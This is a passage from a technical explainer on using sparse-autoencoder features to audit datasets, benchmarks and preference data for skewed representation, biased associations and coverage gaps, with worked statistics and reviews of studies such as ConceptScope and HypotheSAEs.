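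They also considered a simpler measure, the larger of the two conditional frequencies. In the example it is 0.5, because half of the 40 documents also contain the other feature. This measure is easier to explain and keeps the direction of a relationship, as in "most texts about this group are offensive", but it doesn't account for how common each feature is. If a feature fires in 90% of documents, the measure will be about 0.9 when it is paired with nearly any other feature, even an unrelated one. Jiang and colleagues computed both measures on a million sampled pairs. The conditional frequency had many more high values, which made it hard to set a threshold, so they mainly used NPMI.

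Most pairs with a high NPMI are uninteresting, such as a feature for dogs paired with one for pets. Jiang and colleagues therefore keep only pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings, and drop pairs where a label describes only syntax. They also found pairs that fired on the same token or neighbouring ones, often because a poor label hid that both features responded to the same thing. The method could recover unusual combinations they had planted even when only 10 of 10,000 texts contained them.

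NPMI is unreliable for rare features because it doesn't account for the amount of evidence. Two features that each fire in only one document get the maximum score of 1 if it is the same document. An auditor should set a minimum count for each feature and for each pair before ranking the pairs.

### The reference dataset

A feature's firing frequency is informative only when compared with a baseline. Suppose a feature for women fires in 85% of a collection of nurses' biographies. The collection is heavily skewed toward women compared with biographies from all professions, where the feature fires in 50%. This shows an association between nursing and women that a model could learn. But the collection is close to proportionate compared with a country's nursing workforce, 87% of whom are women, so it does not substantially misrepresent the share of women among nurses.

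*Qwen-Scope* looks for toxic features by comparing toxic text with clean text in the same language. Bohacek and colleagues need no second dataset because they score each feature in a benchmark against the average feature in that benchmark. Scoring against an internal average can show which features dominate, but not what a comparable benchmark would contain.

Comparing a dataset with a second one has a statistical advantage over comparing it with a census or another outside figure, because the feature's errors affect both measurements. If a feature fires on two thirds of the documents where it should, true frequencies of 30% and 15% are measured as 20% and 10%. The first dataset still has twice as much, although the gap has shrunk from 15 points to 10. Compared with an outside figure of 30%, the measured 20% would wrongly suggest a shortage. The advantage disappears if the feature works better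 on one dataset than on the other, for example because only one is in English.

The best reference dataset differs from the audited data only in the property being investigated. To compare chatbots, Jiang and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, so any difference in subject matter had to come from the answers. For a filtered dataset, the natural reference is the data before filtering.

### Sampling error

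An audit usually runs on a sample, and two samples from the same source will differ a little. The standard error measures how much. For a frequency difference it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{f(A)\,(1-f(A))}{N_A} + \frac{f(B)\,(1-f(B))}{N_B}}$$

If a feature fires in 12 of 1,000 documents in one set and 87 of 1,000 in the other, the standard error of the difference is 0.955 percentage points. The 7.5-point difference is about 7.9 standard errors, far more than chance would produce.

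A difference in a single feature is usually called significant if it exceeds about 2 standard errors, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. An audit that compares 65,536 features at this threshold would flag some 3,300 of them even if the two datasets came from the same source. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to about 4.95 standard errors. For a feature that fires in about 5% of documents, the difference must then be about 4.8 percentage points with 1,000 documents in each dataset, or 1.5 points with 10,000.

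The 3-point minimum that Jiang and colleagues use is therefore strict for some features and loose for others. With 1,000 documents in each set, a rise from 1% to 4% is 4.3 standard errors. For a feature that fires in half of all documents, a 3-point difference is only 1.3 standard errors, and chance produces a difference at least that large nearly one time in five. In very large datasets, differences of a fraction of a point become statistically significant without being important. It makes sense to require both a minimum difference and a minimum number of standard errors.

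Testing fewer features lowers the threshold for significance, to about 3.8 standard errors for an auditor who names 300 relevant features before looking at the results. Testing pairs raises it, because 65,536 features form about 2.1 billion pairs, and a Bonferroni correction over all of them requires about 6.7 standard errors. Less strict methods, including the knockoff tests described in a later section, allow some false findings but limit the share of findings that are false.

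The standard-error formula is unreliable for rare features. If a feature fires in four of 1,000 documents from one source and none from the other, the formula gives a difference of 2 standard errors, which looks borderline significant. But Fisher's exact test gives a 12% chance of a split at least that lopsided when the feature is equally common in both sources. The exact test is safer for counts below about ten.

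The features at the top of a ranking got there partly through luck, so their measured differences tend to be too large, even when the differences are real. Ranking features on one part of the data and measuring their differences on another corrects for this. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team chose features on 4,000 texts for each language in its toxicity data and tested them on a separate 1,000.

A feature that never fires needs its own calculation, because the formula gives a standard error of zero. If its true rate is $p$, the chance that it fires in none of 2,000 documents is $(1-p)^{2000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.15%. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.15%, which could still mean up to 1,500 documents in a dataset of a million. Dividing 3 by the number of documents gives approximately the same bound, so ruling out a rate above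 one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 documents in which the feature never fires. The bound applies only to how often the feature fires, and doesn't cover a concept that has no feature in the dictionary.

### Length, duplicates, language and formatting

A difference can pass every test of significance and still reflect something other than content.

Document length is the most common source of error in yes/no counts, because a longer text gives a feature more chances to fire. A feature that fires at random on one token in 1,000 will fire at least once in 9.5% of 100-token answers and in 39% of 500-token answers. If one model writes 100-token answers and another writes 500-token answers, this feature and others like it will show a difference of about 30 percentage points from length alone. Cutting every text to the same number of tokens removes the problem but loses the endings of longer texts.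 Splitting texts into chunks of equal length keeps everything, but chunks from one document resemble each other and don't count as independent evidence.

Duplicates make a result look more certain than it is, because the standard error assumes that each document is a separate draw. If every document in both sets of the earlier example appeared five times, there would be only 200 distinct documents on each side. The difference would still be 7.5 points, but that would be 3.5 standard errors instead of 7.9, which is below the Bonferroni threshold. Auditors should remove copies and near-copies before counting, including texts generated from one template, and record how many they removed, since heavy duplication is itself a finding.

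Paired data, such as two models' answers to the same prompts, need a different adjustment, based on how often the feature fires in only one of the two answers. If the 12 prompts on which it fires for the first model are all among the 87 on which it fires for the second, the models differ on only 75 prompts, and the difference rises to about 9 standard errors.

The mix of languages can produce a difference that isn't present in any single language. Say that a feature fires in 10% of English texts and 2% of Chinese texts, in both of two datasets. If one dataset is 80% English and the other 20%, the overall frequencies are 8.4% and 3.6%, a gap of 4.8 points. To remove it, the auditor computes the difference within each language and then averages:

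$$\Delta_j^{\text{strat}} = \sum_{g} w_g \,\bigl(f_{j,g}(A) - f_{j,g}(B)\bigr)$$

Here $g$ runs over the languages, and the weights $w_g$ add up to 1 and are the same for both datasets. The result in this example is zero. The same formula works for length bands, file types or websites.

Stratifying doesn't help if the feature covers only some languages. The Qwen Team searched for toxic features separately in each of 13 languages and compared the ten best from each. Related European languages shared more of these features than distant language pairs did. A toxicity count based on features found in English may therefore be too low for other languages, so the auditor should select features separately for each language.

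Formatting can fill the top of a ranking with features unrelated to the subject. One of the ten features with the highest coverage in the benchmarks that Bohacek and colleagues examined represented the boundary between conversations. An auditor can avoid most of this by using the same prompt template for both datasets and leaving the template's own tokens out of the pooling. The first token of each text is also worth leaving out. When the Qwen Team trained their dictionaries, they filtered out extremely large activations, which appeared most often on first tokens in two of their models, so the dictionaries didn't learn to represent them.

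When a confound varies continuously, an auditor can use a partial correlation, which removes the part of a relationship that a third variable explains. *Qwen-Scope* uses one to test whether benchmarks that share more features also rank models more similarly. General ability is a confound here because better-trained models improve on every benchmark. After controlling for it with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the correlation between feature overlap and ranking similarity rose from 0.68 to 0.76.

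Matching can also remove the difference an auditor is looking for. If one model gives longer answers because it adds warnings to everything, equalising length will hide some of the warnings. Running the comparison with and without matching shows how much of a difference comes with the extra length.

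## Finding skewed representation and biased associations in a dataset

Once an auditor has ruled out length, duplicates and formatting, a large difference in a feature's frequency or strength probably reflects the content of the data. Whether that difference is a bias depends on whether the word means unequal frequency, an unwanted association or unfair treatment. For example, a collection of office photographs has unequal frequency if 80% of the people in it are men. It has an unwanted association between sex and role if the women mostly sit at reception desks and the men mostly sit in meetings. Unfair treatment occurs if a hiring tool trained on the photographs ranks a woman below an equally qualified man.

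Skewed representation and biased associations can occur separately. A dataset can be 80% men and still show men and women in the same roles, while another can be half women but show all of them as receptionists.

Feature statistics can show that a concept is over- or underrepresented relative to a suitable reference dataset. They can also show associations, either by comparing a feature across classes or by counting which features fire together. They can only suggest where to look for unfair treatment, because a dataset's contents seldom record how people are treated.

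### What belongs to a class

ConceptScope, Choi and Lim's method for images with class labels, looks for associations between a class and its surroundings by sorting the features active in that class into three types. Target features stand for concepts that define the class, such as a turtle's shell. Context features stand for whatever else appears in the pictures, such as sand or open water. Bias features are context features that are unusually strong in that class.

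The reader model is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Choi and Lim trained a dictionary of 32,768 features on its activations for about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. They dropped features whose value for a whole image never exceeded 0.5, because weaker features didn't show clear concepts. They also dropped those with an average strength above 0.1, because these fired on too many images to interpret. That left 3,103 features, which GPT-4o labelled for about $7. The sorting doesn't use these labels, so a bad label can't put a feature in the wrong group.

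To separate target from context, Choi and Lim hide parts of each picture. A feature's values on the patches show where in the image it fires, so they can mask that region or keep only that region. CLIP then scores how well the altered picture matches the name of the class. Write $m(x)$ for the score of image $x$ against its class name, $m_{-c}(x)$ for the score after masking the region of feature $c$, and $m_{+c}(x)$ for the score with only that region left. Necessity $N$ and sufficiency $S$ are averages over the $n$ images of the class:

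$$N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m(x_i)}{m_{-c}(x_i)}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m_{+c}(x_i)}{m(x_i)}$$

Necessity is above 1 if hiding the region makes the match worse. Sufficiency is above 1 if the region alone matches the class name better than the whole picture does. The feature's alignment score is the average of the two.

For ImageNet's freight car class, the original score was 0.25. Hiding the region of the "freight train" feature lowered it to 0.20, and keeping only that region raised it to 0.27. The feature's necessity is therefore 1.25, its sufficiency 1.08 and its alignment score about 1.17, which makes it a target feature. Hiding the railway tracks or the graffiti on the wagons barely changed the score, and keeping only those regions lowered it, so both are context.

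Choi and Lim compute alignment scores from 128 images per class, and only for the 20 strongest features, because the rest contribute very little. A feature counts as a target if its score is at least $\alpha$ standard deviations above the class average, and as context otherwise. Over six datasets, $\alpha = 0$ separated targets from context most cleanly on average, though $\alpha = 1$ did slightly better on ImageNet. Because the cutoff is relative to the class average, a class whose strongest features all define it will still have some of them classed as context.

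CLIP could also distort the sorting, because its training images contain the same associations that the auditor is looking for. Choi and Lim tested this by cutting albatrosses out of 100 photographs and pasting them onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP matched the images to the word "albatross" more closely over ocean (0.281) than over forest (0.252). But alignment scores depend on relative changes, and the seabird feature scored 1.05 and 1.15 on the two backgrounds, while the ocean and forest features stayed between 0.83 and 0.88. In a wider check on three datasets, versions of CLIP trained on different data mostly agreed on which features were target and which were context (a Cohen's kappa of 0.875, where 1 is perfect agreement).

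### The bias rule and features common to every class

The last step picks the bias features from the context features. Let $\bar{s}_j(y)$ be the average strength of feature $j$ over the images of class $y$, and let $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y$ be the mean and standard deviation of these strengths over the context features of that class. Choi and Lim flag a feature if

$$\bar{s}_j(y) \ge \mu_y + \sigma_y.$$

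Suppose a turtle class has five context features. The beach feature has a strength of 0.12 and the other four have 0.02 each. The mean is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the threshold is 0.08 and only the beach feature gets flagged.

Choi and Lim describe a bias concept as one with a strong correlation with specific classes, but this rule uses numbers from only one class at a time and doesn't compare the feature's strength with its strength in other classes. For example, a blue sky feature might have a strength of 0.09 in every class of a dataset. In a class where the other four context features are at 0.02, the threshold is about 0.06, so the rule flags the sky. It would do the same in every similar class, even though the sky doesn't help distinguish one class from another.

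The only safeguard is the earlier filter, which removes features with an average strength above 0.1 across ImageNet. It would not remove the sky feature in the example. The filter may also work poorly on other datasets. Choi and Lim apply their ImageNet dictionary to Food101, a dataset of food photographs. A feature for plates could easily be rare across ImageNet but strong in nearly every class of Food101, so the rule would probably report plates as a bias of soup, steak and cake.

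An auditor can correct for this by dividing a feature's strength in one class by its average strength in the others. The sky feature would have a ratio of 1. If the beach feature averages 0.004 outside the turtle class, its ratio would be 30. The sky could still matter to someone who needs pictures taken at night, but that imbalance is across the whole dataset, so it calls for a comparison with another dataset.

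The rule also compares raw strengths across features, which favours large backgrounds over small objects. A background with a value of 1 on 60% of the patches in 40% of the images has an average strength of 0.24. An object with a value of 3 on 2% of the patches in 90% of the images has an average strength of only 0.054, although it appears in more than twice as many images. For objects that people wear or hold, an auditor should also look at firing frequency.

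### Known and unknown skews in images

Choi and Lim first checked whether single features track human-annotated concepts. They used six datasets covering objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions. For each concept, they used labelled training images to choose the best feature and a threshold for its value, then measured how well that feature identified the concept in test images. The average F1 was 0.72, with the highest score for objects (0.83) and the lowest for emotions (0.55) and textures (0.57).

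The alternative was to have a vision-language model caption each image and a language model decide whether the caption implied the concept. This scored 0.58 with LLaVA-NeXT, the better of two captioning models. The score was low mainly because the captions left things out. For example, one caption called blond hair "light-colored". On actions, the captions did slightly better than the features (0.80 against 0.78). The captioning models had only 2.7 and 8 billion parameters, and current ones would probably narrow the gap.

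An auditor without labelled images should expect a score below 0.72, because they would have to guess both the feature and its threshold. Precision and recall averaged 0.73 and 0.74, which means missed images and false alarms roughly cancel out when the flagged images are counted, so the estimated frequency of a concept could be about right even if around a quarter of the flagged images don't contain it. The audit would be much less reliable for choosing which images to remove.

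The second test used datasets with a planted bias. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the water birds are in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the land birds are in front of a forest. In the training set of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, about 93% of the people with blond hair are women. NICO++ has six classes, such as mammals and plants, each tied to one kind of background in 75%, 90% or 95% of its training images. Choi and Lim found the bias features of each class in the training set, then took the ten test images on which each feature was strongest and measured the share that contained the planted background or attribute, called the precision at 10.

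| Dataset | ConceptScope | Best of three other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA | 100% | 100% |
| NICO++ (75% tied) | 72.9% | 60.0% |
| NICO++ (90% tied) | 73.1% | 66.7% |
| NICO++ (95% tied) | 74.0% | 65.0% |

The other methods train a classifier on the biased images and look for patterns in its mistakes. They can fail if the test set has the same skew as the training set, because the classifier then makes few mistakes that reveal the bias. ConceptScope examines the training images without a classifier. It clearly outperformed the other methods on NICO++, but the evaluation only covers the top ten images for planted biases. A method that also flagged blue sky in every class would score just as well, so the results don't show how many flags in a real audit would be false.

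On real datasets, Choi and Lim found an average of 2.45 bias features per class. In ImageNet and the scene dataset SUN397, mannequins often wear necklaces, bridegrooms tend to appear in East Asian settings, and outdoor ice rinks look like New York City. Reptiles are often in terrariums, balance beams are mostly at gymnastics competitions, and some dog breeds are mostly at dog shows. The percentages for these findings come from counting images where the feature's value exceeds 0.5, so a careful auditor would annotate a sample before quoting them.

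At 2.45 flags per class, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give about 2,450. Many are harmless or even correct. Balance beams, for example, are found mainly at gymnastics events. The bridegroom finding is more serious because it ties a role that exists everywhere to one culture. The statistics can't separate harmless flags from serious ones, so somebody has to go through the list.

### Accuracy when the usual context is missing

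An association in the training data matters most if models come to depend on it. To look for signs of this, Choi and Lim divided each class's test images into four groups, according to whether the target and bias features were stronger or weaker than their average in that class's training images. They then measured the accuracy of 34 models trained on ImageNet on each group.

1. Images with strong target and strong bias features, such as a clearly visible turtle on a beach, had the highest accuracy.
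2. Images with strong target but weak bias features came next.
3. Images with weak target but strong bias features were third.
4. Images in which both were weak had the lowest accuracy.

The order was the same on ImageNet's test images and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes. Accuracy was lower without the beach, and lower still without the turtle's parts. The models that did best on the first group tended to do best on the fourth, so a better model reduced the problem without any step aimed at the bias.

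This fits the idea that the models use the background as a shortcut, but it isn't proof. Turtles away from beaches are often underwater, where pictures are darker and murkier, and that alone could make them harder to recognize. Pasting the same turtle onto several backgrounds, as Choi and Lim did with the albatrosses, would separate the two explanations.

### Offensive language and group names in text

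Text collections often have no class labels, so Jiang and colleagues look for pairs of features that fire in the same documents more often than chance would predict. They rank the pairs by normalised mutual information, described in the previous section, and keep those whose feature labels have unrelated meanings.

Jiang and colleagues used the test in which ten generated texts were planted among 990 documents from the Pile and the smaller Gemma dictionary found nothing. Besides the Croatian text full of emojis, the planted texts included discussions of baseball rules in slang and arguments for conservative economics in an academic tone. With the Llama 3.3 70B dictionary, the candidates included feature pairs matching all the planted combinations. A language model that read the same documents and proposed correlations found the planted ones unreliably, and its answers changed when the documents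 were reshuffled.

In a larger version with 10,000 documents, the language model read batches of 1,000. When the planted texts made up 1% of the collection, it detected the baseball slang in all ten batches, the academic tone in two and the Croatian emojis in one. When they made up 0.2%, it found one of the four planted correlations in a single batch and missed the other three.

The feature method had an advantage it would lack in a real audit, because Jiang and colleagues knew what they had planted and could search the candidate pairs for labels containing words like "Croatian" or "emoji". An auditor would have to notice the same pair in a list full of unrelated ones. The list still narrows the search, and the share of relevant pairs in it grew as the researchers planted more texts.

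Jiang and colleagues then applied the method to 5,000 internet comments from the CivilComments dataset. Features for offensive language fired together with features for race, gender and religion. To check these pairs, they wrote new labels for both features and had a language model judge which comments matched each label. This check confirmed most of the associations. The language model that proposed its own correlations failed to find similar ones and mostly suggested pairs about politics and tone. For example, it paired criticism of the media with Russian election interference, but none of the comments used for checking contained both.

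This pattern could arise because commenters are insulting the groups, because they are quoting insults to condemn them, or because the "offensive language" feature responds partly to the groups' names. Only the first is hostility in the data, and the third is a measurement flaw. Reading a few dozen of the comments would usually show which explanation is right. In all three cases, a toxicity filter trained on these comments could learn to treat any mention of a religion as a sign of abuse.

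Some associations only reflect where the text came from. In the Pile, features for questions and answers fired with features for software because the collection includes many threads from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Biographical features fired with features for category lists because the collection also includes Wikipedia. An auditor can remove such pairs by counting co-occurrences within each source separately.

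### From training data to a trained model

Jiang and colleagues traced one association from the data to a model's behaviour. The developers of Tulu 3, a family of open models, made one of the models by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of prompts and answers. Among 10,000 of these pairs, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt were associated with a feature for "hope" in the answer. Reading the examples showed that this was because many answers to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". A language model searching the same data for correlations did not find this one.

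The researchers then tried to work out which property of the prompt was responsible. They searched for further correlations and compared subsets of the data, and found five candidates, including whether the problem had several parts and whether it involved a character. They then wrote new prompts that varied these properties and ran the trained model on them.

Tulu 3 did write the sentence, especially when a prompt had several parts and a character. The original pattern was in maths, but coding questions with those two properties also triggered it, more often than coding questions without them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another fine-tuned version of the same base model, never wrote it, so the behaviour very likely came from Tulu's training data. The Tulu developers had prompted the model that generated the data to format its answers this way, but it isn't clear whether they wanted Tulu 3 to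 learn to do the same.

The sentence is harmless. The experiment is valuable because it measured how changing the prompts affected the model, while the turtle photographs and the CivilComments pairs are only observations. It also showed that the model had learned a slightly different rule from the one its developers intended. An auditor who finds a worrying association, such as one between a nationality and crime, could test a model trained on the data in the same way.

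### What predicts a chosen answer

Developers train chatbots partly on preference data, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. If annotators systematically favour something undesirable, the chatbot may learn it. Researchers usually test attributes they have named in advance, such as length or flattery. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead turns the data into written principles that people can inspect for bias. It does not use sparse features, which offer another way to find preferences nobody thought to name.

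Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, developed the general method, called HypotheSAEs, on other kinds of text. They trained an autoencoder on text embeddings, in which a single list of numbers represents a whole document, and then predicted an outcome $y$ from the matrix $Z$ of feature values. For numerical outcomes, the prediction minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert \mathbf{y} - Z\boldsymbol{\beta}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\boldsymbol{\beta}\rVert_1.$$

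The penalty on the weights $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ sets most of them to exactly zero. The remaining features predict the outcome, and a language model then labels them. If two features carry nearly the same information, the penalty may keep only one, so a feature with zero weight may still be related to the outcome.

This method produced 60 hypotheses about news headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews, and 45 of them were statistically significant. Each of the three methods it was compared with produced at most 24 significant hypotheses. For example, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and headlines containing a question for the reader got fewer.

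The auditor cares about the concept in the label, though, and the regression selected a feature. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on how far the two can differ. Let $G(Z)$ be the gap in the average outcome between texts where a feature $Z$ fires and texts where it doesn't, and $G(\hat{Z})$ the same gap for the concept $\hat{Z}$. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\lvert G(\hat{Z}) - G(Z)\rvert \le \frac{1-\min\{\text{recall},\text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\,\Pr[Z=0]\}}.$$

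Suppose a feature and its concept each occur in 10% of answers, and precision and recall are both 0.8. The feature's preference gap can then differ from the concept's by at most 0.2 divided by 0.9, or about 22 percentage points. If annotators choose answers with the feature 30 points more often than others, they must choose answers with the concept at least 8 points more often. With precision and recall of 0.73, close to the averages for images in ConceptScope, the bound is 30 points, so the same gap could occur even if the concept made no difference. This is a worst case, but it is a good reason to measure the concept directly before reporting a preference for it.

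### Preferences for refusals, formatting and slang

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to preference data in *What's in My Human Feedback?* They subtract the embedding of one answer from that of the other and train an autoencoder on the differences, so each feature describes a way the two answers differ. Each dataset gets its own dictionary of only 32 features, with about four active per pair. A language model labels each feature from five pairs. A second model reads 300 new pairs and uses only the label to judge which answer has more of the property. They drop features whose values don't correlate significantly with these judgements.

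For each remaining feature $z_j$, they fit a separate model of the chance that annotators choose the first answer:

$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma x)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and $x$ is the difference in word count, included because annotators often prefer longer answers. If $\beta_j$ is 0.5, a rise of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.65. Movva and colleagues also convert the result into a change in win rate, which is easier to read.

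They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with one correct answer, such as maths problems. The datasets include LMArena, where website users vote between two chatbots; HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers; PRISM and Community Alignment, both built around conversations about values; and votes from Reddit.

| Dataset | How the answer differs from the other one | Change in win rate | Prevalence |
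|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points | 10% |

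HH-RLHF annotators penalise answers that go along with dangerous requests, while LMArena users vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Developers often train a model on several datasets, and mixing these two would give it contradictory signals about safety. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in LMArena and trained on the corrected data, which improved safety on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by 37% with no loss in general performance. This is good evidence that the feature corresponds to something in the data that affects training.

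Two broader checks support the features. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features, against 33.3% for four random inactive ones. The features also predicted choices with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.766 for a reward model trained for the task. They therefore capture about two thirds of the reward model's gain over guessing. They would miss a bias in the remaining third, and a dictionary of 32 features is too small to include a prejudice that affects one pair in a thousand.

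The regressions also don't establish why annotators chose as they did. They control only for length, and answers that refuse a request may also be vaguer or more repetitive. Movva and colleagues say that the features may not cause the choices, but that a model can learn from them either way. The correlation can therefore help a developer predict what training will do, even if the annotators had other reasons, but it isn't enough evidence to accuse them of prejudice. Features that predict class labels can be misleading in a similar way. Jiang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a feature that predicted whether a person or an AI wrote a text fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Linear probes, which a later section covers, can find the same spurious correlations.

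The answers shown to annotators limit the preferences they can express. PRISM and Community Alignment gave their annotators the same instruction, but PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, so its answers differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned the environment or social justice. If both answers in every pair share an outlook, the dataset can't show whether annotators would have preferred a different one.

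### Evidence of unfair treatment

Preference data comes closest to showing how people are treated because it records decisions, but those decisions are about answers, not people. Suppose an auditor applied the same method to student essays and their grades and found that a feature for a regional dialect was associated with lower grades. To call this unfair, the auditor would also have to know that the essays were equally good, and controlling for word count doesn't establish that. A more direct test would have graders mark two versions of the same essay, one with the dialect and one without.

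Peng and colleagues include fairness and auditing among the uses of sparse features. In the essay example, the features could point to a dialect that nobody had thought to check, and an auditor would then use the paired essays to test it.

For a model, an auditor can measure errors by group. ImageNet's bridegrooms tend to appear in East Asian settings, so models trained on it may recognise bridegrooms from elsewhere less often. Choi and Lim's four-way split would show whether accuracy drops on pictures without that setting. If the drop remains among pictures of similar quality, the model works worse for some people than for others. Whether that harms anyone depends on how the model is used, since errors in an identity check would have very different consequences from errors in a photo-sorting app.

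## Finding concepts that a dataset or benchmark lacks

An auditor can look at the bridegroom photographs and see the skew, but a missing concept leaves no examples to inspect. A feature that doesn't fire also proves little, because most features in a large dictionary have no reason to fire on any particular dataset. For example, a knitting feature won't fire on a collection of tax rulings, but that isn't a coverage gap. To report a coverage gap, the auditor needs a separate reason to think that the dataset should contain the concept.

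The simplest way to look for missing concepts is to compare the dataset with the full dictionary and treat every feature that never fires as a candidate. This needs no extra data, but it makes the dictionary's training data the standard for what a dataset should contain, and the list of candidates is very long.

Comparing a dataset with a reference dataset gives a shorter list of possible missing concepts. If a feature for tenants' rights fires in 4% of one collection of legal advice and never in another, the second collection probably has a gap. The comparison can't reveal concepts that both collections lack.

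A human or language-model judge can instead read the feature labels and mark the ones that belong in the dataset's scope. This can reveal a concept that every existing dataset lacks, as long as the dictionary has a feature for it, but a bad label will mislead the judge.

### A coverage score for benchmarks

Bohacek and colleagues start from the full dictionary and look for gaps in benchmarks. Let $A_c$ be the total activation of feature $c$ over all items of a benchmark, after averaging per token within each item, and let $M$ be the number of features in the dictionary. The coverage score compares the feature with the benchmark's average feature:

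$$\chi_c = \frac{A_c}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} A_k}$$

Suppose a dictionary has four features with total activations of 8, 1, 1 and 0. Dividing each total by the average, 2.5, gives scores of 3.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. If the dictionary had four more features that never fire, the average would fall to 1.25 and the original features' scores would become 6.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, even though the benchmark is the same.

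The non-zero scores double because the coverage score equals $M$, the number of features in the dictionary, times the feature's share of all activation. A feature with one ten-thousandth of the activation scores about 4.5 in a dictionary of 45,000 features and 1.6 in one of 16,000. If the larger dictionary splits each concept into finer features, each feature's share is smaller, which roughly cancels the increase in $M$. But if the extra features are dead, or represent subjects far outside the benchmark, they raise the scores of all the other features. An auditor who compares results from two dictionaries should use shares of activation or firing frequencies.

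Very active features also lower the scores of the other features. If the 8 in the example were 98, the average would be 25, and the two features with an activation of 1 would drop from 0.4 to 0.04, even though the text that activates them is the same.

Bohacek and colleagues average each feature's scores over a suite of benchmarks, counting 0 wherever the feature is inactive. They label a feature missing if its average is below a cutoff they give as $e^{-5}$ (about 0.007). Of the remaining features, they label the bottom tenth under-represented and the top tenth over-represented.

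With ten benchmarks, a score of 0.07 in one of them is enough to keep a feature off the missing list. The under-represented label is relative, so a tenth of the features would get it even in a well-balanced suite. The label helps in deciding what to read first, but the number of under-represented features does not measure how good a suite is.

### Ten benchmarks and 314 silent features

The main results, in the June 2026 version of the paper, come from Llama 3.1 8B with Goodfire's dictionary. The ten benchmarks cover factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. Across them, a few features were highly active and many were barely active. Features for football news were among the most active. Many of those among the least active concerned the assistant itself, such as one for keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role-play.

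The analysis found 314 features, about 1% of the dictionary, that no benchmark in the suite covers. Their labels include "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". Each benchmark on its own misses at least 30% of the features, except Vectara, which tests whether models make up claims when they summarise a document.

The count of 314 is probably too low because the features that Goodfire removed from this dictionary can't appear on the list. The relevance analysis by Bohacek and colleagues covers 45,199 of the original 65,536 features.

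Some of the 314 may also be false alarms, because the score for these benchmarks uses only the input text of each test item. A feature for an assistant explaining why it needs more information probably fires mostly on an assistant's replies, so it is unsurprising that it doesn't fire on the questions. When the researchers analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots, they included the models' answers, and a feature for rejecting inappropriate requests was still among the least covered. Leaving out the answers therefore doesn't fully explain the shortage of such material. Still, an auditor should run the answers through the reader model too before reporting that a benchmark lacks refusals.

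### Deciding which silent features matter

A maths benchmark doesn't need to mention football, so the 30% figure isn't a criticism until someone decides what each benchmark should contain. Bohacek and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a definition of each benchmark and a list of its silent features, and it picked out the ones that seemed essential.

The concepts missing from AGI Eval, which consists largely of exam questions, included "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". Those missing from Social IQA, a test about everyday social situations, included "Instructions about how someone should behave or what qualities to embody". LogicBench, a test of logical reasoning, lacked a feature for mathematical and logical concepts in several languages. The researchers then used their web application to look at examples like these.

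Gemini also marked every feature in the dictionary as relevant or irrelevant to each benchmark. The table shows the results on seven of the twelve benchmarks for the Llama dictionary and a smaller one for Gemma 2 2B.

| Benchmark | Relevant features, Llama | Relevant features, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara | 34.5% | 44.3% |
| AGI Eval | 33.0% | 48.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 53.1% |
| Social IQA | 20.9% | 22.6% |
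| LogicBench | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| GSM8K | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| WinoGrande | 4.9% | 8.2% |

WinoGrande, a test of what a missing word in a sentence refers to, is near 5% for Llama because its format is so narrow. For each of these benchmarks, at least 65% of the Llama features are irrelevant, so a list of all silent features would consist mostly of ones that nobody expects to fire. The ranking is similar for both dictionaries, but the percentages differ. Natural Questions, which contains questions people typed into a search engine, is at 31% with one dictionary and 53% with the other. The percentage therefore depends on both the benchmark and the dictionary.

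The list of gaps also depends on the question put to the judge. For the table, Gemini had to judge whether a feature firing would plausibly help or hurt a model's accuracy. For the AGI Eval and Social IQA examples, the judge had to identify concepts that were "absolutely critical" to the benchmark. The first question is looser and would produce a longer list from the same data. An auditor should publish the prompt with the list, and have a subject expert mark a sample of the same labels to see how often the expert and the model agree.

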